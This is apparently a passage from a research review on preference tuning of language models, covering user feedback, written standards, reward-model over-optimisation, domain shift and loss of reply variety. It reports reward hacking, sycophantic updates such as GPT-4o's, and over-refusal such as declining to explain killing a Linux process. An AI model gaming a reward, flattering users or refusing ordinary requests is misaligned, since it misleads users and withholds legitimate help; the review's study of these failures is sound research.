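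Much of this gain did not depend on what users had said. As a control, the researchers trained another model on replies rewritten without any feedback. An AI judge preferred the original Llama's replies to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the control and 52.0% for the model trained on feedback. The control therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement. The method also relied on a conventional reward model to discard bad rewrites and low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gain on the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. A developer who trains on users' corrections with this method still needs a reward model to filter the data, and that model's biases can affect the result.

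Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Praise was rare and sometimes went to replies that fulfilled a request the model should have refused, so they concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write improved replies, either with access to the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained smaller models on each set.

For Vicuna 7B and complaints from WildChat, using the complaint raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaint lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the model's score of 26.0 before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because learning to guess at unstated wishes makes a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

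Many complaints also apply to only one person. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction helps that user, but a model trained on it might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 48% as applicable to anyone asking the same question.

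They nevertheless argue that feedback is more useful than it looks, because AI judges often miss the improvements it produces. They made four flawed versions of each of 500 good replies and asked models to revise them. In one example, they changed a database command so that it deleted all accounts instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with feedback that explained how to fix them. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved from 42.7% to 77.9%. Yet a stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred Gemini Flash's revisions without feedback more often than those with it (37.8% against 27.2%). Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it 54.6% of the time.

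This is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which an AI judge finds no benefit from feedback. However, the planted-error test gave the models unusually helpful feedback, since real users often say only that something is wrong. Gemini Flash resolved 89% of real complaints with the feedback and 70% without it, but human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic measure behind those figures. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the feedback, so they haven't shown that the benefit carries over to later conversations.

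A newer method needs neither a judge nor a reward model during training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each word in a reply before and after the model sees the user's next message:

signal for a word = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet" and the user objects. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.8, but gives it 0.2 with the objection in its context. The signal is log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, so training makes the comma less likely. A word whose probability stays the same gets a signal of zero. The model therefore learns which part of the reply led to the objection, not only that the user was unhappy.

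Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after the model was trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. These tests don't measure whether the models also became better at grounding or at asking questions when needed.

Feedback can also update a profile of the user without changing the model, so one person's preference for vegan recipes would not affect everyone else's answers. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) score the user's next message by simple rules, with words such as "thanks" raising the score and words such as "incorrect" lowering it. The score then adjusts which of the user's stored preferences the assistant retrieves. In tests with simulated users,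 this reduced users' effort, while task success was about the same as with a strong alternative.

Lambert lists other reactions developers might use, such as asking for a new reply, closing the tab or writing an angry message, but warns that a strong optimiser may exploit a more specific reward. Behaviour isn't a neutral measure of quality either, since ratings and behaviour disagreed in *PRISM-X*.

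### What the written standards ask for

A written standard can call for replies that users won't reward at the time. The table compares two written standards, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec as revised during 2025.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying questions | Read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to unstated standards | Weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and usually attempt an answer first |
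| Candour | Be tactful without being dishonest, and don't flatter | Don't flatter, and don't let the wording of a question change the facts in the answer |
| Length | Leave out needless caveats and lectures | Be thorough, but don't waste the user's time with redundant text |
| Long-term interests | Don't encourage reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection | Support the user's ties with other people |

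OpenAI's rule for clarifying questions resembles the earlier formula for when a question is worth asking. The rule tells the assistant to attempt an answer first in most cases, which assumes that a wrong guess usually does little harm. GPT-5.4's tendency not to ask questions may therefore be partly a result of OpenAI's policy, not only a side effect of preference tuning. Anthropic's test for reliance comes closest to the second meaning of "what users want", which is the reply they would endorse on reflection.

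The two companies largely agree on candour, and both standards rule out the behaviour that users rewarded in Cheng's experiments. Neither company can decide in advance how long a reply should be, because that depends on the user and the task.

### From a document to a reward

In Constitutional AI, as Anthropic described it in 2022, a model writes a reply, criticises it in light of a written principle and revises it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of replies according to a principle, and its choices train a reward model as human choices would. In the original version, AI judged harmlessness and people still judged helpfulness. Anthropic now also has Claude use the constitution to produce training documents, example conversations and rankings of replies. OpenAI says less about its method, but lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things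 it considers when it designs rewards.

A principle therefore affects training partly through an AI judge, which decides what the principle means for a particular reply. To apply OpenAI's rule to the question about the dough, the judge must estimate how likely the assistant's first guess is to be right and how bad a mistake would be for the user. If it sees only one reply, it has the same difficulty as a paid annotator. It may also apply a principle in a way the developer didn't intend, as when Claude's rubric for social harmony rewarded replies for not correcting the user. Breaking a standard into many criteria makes grading more consistent, but replies can grow longer under such rubrics.

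A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and its experienced testers knew the document well. The company acknowledged afterwards that stating goals isn't enough without strong tests. It had extensive tests of safety and of how models prioritize instructions, but was still working on tests for other parts of the Spec.

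Outside researchers have begun to check whether models follow these documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 100 statements from developers' standards into test prompts and tried them on 16 models. The developers' own models judged the replies, and compliance differed by up to 20% between developers. A low score is informative because the developer's own model found the failures, but a high score is less reassuring because the replying and judging models may misread a rule in the same way. Rules about clarifying questions and long-term interests are especially hard to check this way, because whether a reply complied may depend on what the user does next.

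## Whether preference tuning carries over to new prompts and domains

Whether the training signal comes from annotators, users or a written standard, it covers only a small sample of what an assistant will later face. Suppose annotators have compared replies to thousands of questions about baking. The tuned assistant may then face a new prompt, such as a question about a leaking boiler. Optimisation may also lead it to produce a new kind of reply, such as a baking answer with twelve headings and a table, when no annotator ever saw a reply like that. Or the standard of quality may be new, as when a user wants the shortest answer that works but the annotators rewarded thoroughness.

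All three are distribution shifts, and an assistant can handle one but fail at another. Most of the tests use summaries, single answers or categories of harmful request, so they provide only indirect evidence about grounding, repair and other conversational norms. *PRISM-X* provides more direct evidence, because people still preferred the tuned models in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject missing from the training data.

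### When optimisation produces unfamiliar replies

A reward model learns from replies that the assistant gave before tuning, then scores the replies that tuning produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as these two sets of replies become less alike. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised an assistant against each small model and checked the results with the large one, treating its "gold" score as true quality. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

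For best-of-N, the true gain follows

true gain = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. For best-of-N the divergence depends only on N, and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. The table gives the true gain when a is 1 and b is 0.25.

| Replies drawn (N) | d | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
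| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, drawing 16 replies brings 90% of the possible gain, and a developer would have to draw 24 million to lose all of it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, d(a − b log d), with its own values of a and b. It moves the assistant much further from the reference model for the same gain, so the same d doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

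Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, selecting for one more point of score brings half a point of quality on average, however far the selection goes. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall.

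Larger reward models and more comparisons both made the decline in true quality milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger assistant started better and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the reference model. The KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier, since true quality at any given distance was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

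Collecting fresh comparisons of the tuned assistant's own replies addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model can then be trained on the kinds of replies that were unfamiliar to it. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the training into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the gain. With a at 1, b at 0.25 and a total distance of 4, a single round gives 2.61 and four rounds give 4. These figures are predictions rather than measured results, and they assume that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

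A bigger limitation is that the gold standard was itself a reward model. The experiment compares a small model with a large one and doesn't measure how far the large one departs from people. If annotators overlook errors in confident replies, as they did in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, a gold model trained on their choices will tend not to penalise those errors. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic that came closer to human judgement. The researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised an assistant against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the assistant's score on that reward model no longer raised its score on the other. Even this test can't detect a mistake that the annotators of both halves shared.

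### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning is that comparisons give information only about the replies in them, so a developer with M comparisons can do little better than find the best of about M candidates. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of M random candidates is about √(2 log M) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly as M increases.

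The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller ones trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. If the peak gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing the data 500-fold raises it by only about 40%, and doubling the data again adds less than 3%. The formula fitted the results well, but for the smallest reward model log M fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The evidence is therefore stronger for very slow growth than for this exact formula.

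The rule also sets how hard to optimise, with a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-N, this means that N should grow roughly in proportion to that number. A developer who optimises harder without collecting more data risks the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, so their result has the same main weakness as the earlier one.

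Theoretical results on the benefit of more data can be more encouraging when prompts and replies resemble those in training. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a generalisation bound that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as much data makes it ten times tighter. But they assume a linear reward and training data that cover the relevant features, and that coverage is doubtful for new kinds of prompts and replies.

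### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open whether DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-N curve, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as their reinforcement learning curve, so the exact form remains unsettled. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

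The study also found that smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. What carries over to new data in these cases may therefore be a surface bias rather than the annotators' judgement.

A DPO-tuned assistant's probabilities imply a score for each reply, and developers sometimes use these scores to label new pairs for another round of training. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences. They trained three small models of each kind on UltraFeedback, Arena or HH-RLHF, then tested how often each picked the preferred reply in that dataset and in five others.

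The ordinary reward model and the implicit reward were equally good on familiar data, where the ordinary model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data it was ahead in more than 90%. Across the five unfamiliar settings, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Lin and colleagues then tested two of the shifts separately, new prompts and new replies, and the implicit reward did worse on both. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news. For new replies, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama 3 8B write fresh replies, which GPT-4 compared.

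The difference also affected how well the assistants performed. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters beat GPT-4 in 5.9% of comparisons before DPO and 10.1% after it. Two further rounds raised the figure to 13.9% when an ordinary reward model labelled the new replies, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. This is a reason to keep a separate reward model when training continues on new replies. The result doesn't show that one round of DPO makes a worse assistant than one round of RLHF, since a model can write good replies and still rank other models' replies poorly.

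### Early evidence on new prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning alone, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In one task, models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on summarising news articles. In the other, models trained to follow short instructions were tested on either a more varied public collection of instructions or requests with several steps that built on one another. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer.

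RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning in every test, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. However, performance fell by about the same amount for both kinds of model when the prompts changed from Reddit to news, and also on the varied instructions. RLHF lost clearly less only on the requests with several steps. These results suggest that the benefits of RLHF carry over to new prompts, but that it seldom makes a model more robust to the change.

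The reward model generalized well to news articles. Its accuracy was 75.8% on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, and some of that difference was unavoidable because annotators agree less about news. Best-of-16 still did worse on news than on Reddit. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model writing poorer candidate summaries rather than to the reward model's choice among them.

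Two later papers caution against a general rule that reinforcement learning generalises and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only memorises. In the decision-making tasks of *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), SFT models failed on reworded instructions largely because every training example had used the same prompt. When the training data included varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT models matched or beat those trained with reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simplified model that SFT generalises when the training data give enough weight to the answers that new problems need. Neither paper studied preferences, but both suggest that the breadth of the data can matter as much as the training method.

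### Five methods in three pairs of domains

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran a much broader comparison. They started from raw versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, trained them on preferences from a source domain, and tested them there and in a target domain. The three pairs of domains were

- summaries of Reddit posts, then summaries of news articles;
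- answers to questions on Reddit's AskEngineers forum, then on its AskCulinary forum;
- replies to requests for help with cybercrime, then with violence and physical harm.

They tested supervised fine-tuning and five preference-tuning methods: DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. KTO learns from single replies marked as good or bad. ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one step, without a reference model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. For summaries and answers, GPT-5-nano judged whether the model's output was better than a human-written one. For harmful requests, the score was the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

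The table gives win rates for Llama's summaries after training on Reddit data alone. The gap is the Reddit win rate minus the news win rate, so a negative gap means the model did better on news.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | +29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | +23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | +31.8 |
| KTO, with no supervised stage | 79.0% | 41.0% | +38.0 |
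| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | +25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | +3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO, KTO and ORPO, which learn from a fixed set of examples, specialise too much in the source domain, and that GRPO avoids this. The gaps between Reddit and news performance support them, but DPO, PPO and GRPO all reached similar win rates on news, 58 to 60%, far above supervised fine-tuning. DPO's gap is large because its Reddit results were excellent, which is no disadvantage to a user who wants news summaries. PPO's negative gap doesn't show better transfer either, because its Reddit summaries were worse than those of the supervised model it started from.

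In the paper's main table, the DPO figures appear to be for DPO applied directly to the raw model. DPO after supervised fine-tuning, the usual two-stage recipe, appears to score 85.2% and 38.3%. If so, that recipe has a gap of 46.9 points and improves news summaries by only about 2 points, which would make the case against DPO much stronger.

The results also depended on the starting model. Raw OLMo's gap was only 2.6 points. After supervised fine-tuning on both domains and DPO on Reddit preferences, it won 87.8% of comparisons on Reddit, but its gap grew to 20.9 points.

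### Engineers' answers to cooks' questions

For the two question forums, the gaps stayed within about 8 points in either direction. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that helpfulness transfers easily. Several of the gaps were negative, including those for raw Llama (−6.8), PPO (−8.2) and GRPO (−6.7 to −7.8).

A small gap can also mean that tuning changed very little, so there was no improvement to carry over. For example, raw Llama beat the human answer on 61.4% of the cooking questions, and the version tuned with DPO on engineering preferences beat it on 61.5%.

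The judge had also overlooked answers written in the wrong style for the forum. For example, one person asked whether the chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the meat or stop the fat from smoking. The model tuned on engineers' preferences explained fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. The reasoning was sensible, but a cook wouldn't answer another cook that way. When the researchers told the judge to penalise such answers, models trained only on engineering data lost 3 to 4 points.

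This is the closest the study comes to a conversational norm, that of fitting tone and detail to the listener. It suggests that general helpfulness can carry over to a new subject even when tone and level of detail do not. The difference of several points is modest, though, and depends on an AI judge's assessment of how cooks talk.

### Refusals in a new category

Safety training carried over unevenly. Raw Llama gave an unflagged reply to 38.4% of requests about cybercrime and 32.9% of those about violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime raised these figures only to 43.9% and 39.5%. KTO applied directly to OLMo produced much larger gains, from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence.

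The measure counts only flagged replies, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Refusing too much is also a failure to generalise. Lambert recalls early chat models that wouldn't explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, because they had learned to treat the word "kill" as a sign of violence instead of working out what the user meant. He warns against blaming RLHF itself for this, since the developers' guidelines for the data and the models' standing instructions also played a part.

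### Synthetic preferences from the new domain

A developer who has prompts from a new domain but no human preferences for them can generate synthetic preferences. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write three replies to each target prompt, then labelled all three as preferred and the original human reply as rejected. They assigned these labels without comparing the replies in each pair, but a judge preferred Llama's reply in about 97% of a sample of 400 pairs.

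To see why this helped, they also had the larger model write replies to the source prompts. The table gives Llama's win rates on news summaries.

| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human data from Reddit | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| Synthetic data from Reddit | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| Synthetic data from news | 83.4% | 78.5% |

With DPO, about 5 of the 20 points gained came from the larger model's better writing and 16 from the move to the right domain (the parts add up to 21 because of rounding). A tenth of the synthetic data worked nearly as well as all of it. Karouzos and colleagues reasonably conclude that relevant data matter more than the choice of tuning method.

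The best result on news, 83.4%, came from imitating the larger model without preference tuning, and the DPO version did worse. DPO caused a larger drop for OLMo on harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning on synthetic replies, OLMo scored 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, but adding DPO cut these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO did not cause such drops. In the forum tests, synthetic data raised Llama's win rate for cooking questions from about 60% to between 72% and 76%, and the DPO version gained another 3.5 points when the judge took the forum's style into account.

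These win rates depend heavily on the judge's preferences, since the model is trained on the kind of reply the judge prefers and tested against the kind it rejects. Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge against people on 60 pairs from each forum. It agreed with individual annotators 62 to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69 to 77% of the time. The judge was therefore about as good as another annotator, but the annotators agreed little more than they would by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cooking, where 1 is perfect. Karouzos and colleagues did not check the judge on news summaries, where the gains were largest.

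### Less variety in the replies

Better results in a new domain often come with more uniform replies. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of any one post were much more alike, in wording and in meaning, than after supervised fine-tuning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no real difference. Early tests on the instruction-following models also showed no real difference, but the measures were poorly suited to those models' longer answers.

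Unlike the studies of metaphors about time, this comparison shows that the tuning itself reduced variety, at least in summaries. A stronger KL penalty lowered variety further, along with quality, even though it should have preserved variety by keeping the model closer to the supervised one. Kirk and colleagues don't know why. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that the supervised and reward-based stages affect different kinds of variety, so the whole loss shouldn't be attributed to one stage alone.

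Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test with Llama. They measured variety in meaning as 1 minus the average similarity between summaries of the same text. It was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO. With synthetic news data, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the methods that learn from fixed examples. It stayed higher with PPO (0.22) and GRPO (0.25), perhaps because they learn from the model's own replies rather than directly from the larger model's text.

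Models trained on the synthetic data described articles on food fads, a Greek island and football technology in the same way, beginning with what "the article discusses" and going on to what the author argues or recommends. This template appeared in about 10% of their summaries, almost exactly the larger model's own rate, and in about 0.2% of those written by people. Such uniformity across subjects is harder to excuse than sixteen similar summaries of one article, which may be no loss because a reader needs only one. The judge saw one summary at a time, and each was fluent, so the win rates did not reflect the repetition. A user who talks with the same assistant every day would be much more likely to notice it.

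### When the standard of quality changes

A change in the standard of quality is the hardest shift to test, because people who judge replies differently usually write different prompts too. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. For helpfulness they used HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and part of HH-RLHF, and for harmlessness they used another part of HH-RLHF and two safety datasets. A reply can be better by the rules of one dataset and worse by those of another, even if both are labelled as measuring "helpfulness".

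The study concerns weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels new pairs for a larger one. Researchers use this setup to imitate a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hope the larger model will become more accurate than the small one.

In Le and colleagues' ordinary weak-to-strong runs, the larger model's advantage over its teacher usually carried over to unfamiliar data. It averaged 1.2 percentage points on familiar data and 2.4 on unfamiliar data. Results varied by dataset, and a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback labels beat its teacher by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback, 0.6 on HH-RLHF and 5.8 on HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues argue that success on the familiar dataset can hide failure on others, and some of their results, such as the smaller gain on HH-RLHF, fit that argument.

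Accuracy carried over less well. The ordinary weak-to-strong models fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.0 point on familiar ones. The researchers calculated this ceiling from strong models trained on real labels. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.2 of the 6.4 points to the small model's labels. The other 5.2 remained even when the large model learned from the original labels, so most of the loss comes from the difference between the datasets, and better labels from the same source would not remove it.

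The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the reward model when its internal activations move away from those of the model it started from. This is meant to preserve general knowledge that training on one dataset might overwrite. ANCHOR reduced the shortfall on unfamiliar data from 6.4 points to 5.5, and turned the shortfall on familiar data into a slight lead. But a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on HH-RLHF, regardless of the penalty's strength. If two groups of annotators want different things, preserving the model's earlier knowledge doesn't indicate which group's preferences it should now follow.

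Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, writing style and labelling procedure as well as in standards, so we can't attribute all of the 5.2 points to a change in standards. *RMGAP* isolated such a change better by keeping the replies the same and changing only the user's stated preference. Even the best reward models handled these changes poorly.

The same design would work for conversational norms. One group of annotators could choose between a clarifying question and a direct answer without seeing what followed, and another could judge the same pairs after seeing how each conversation ended. If a reward model were trained on the first group's choices and tested on the second's, only the standard of judgment would change.
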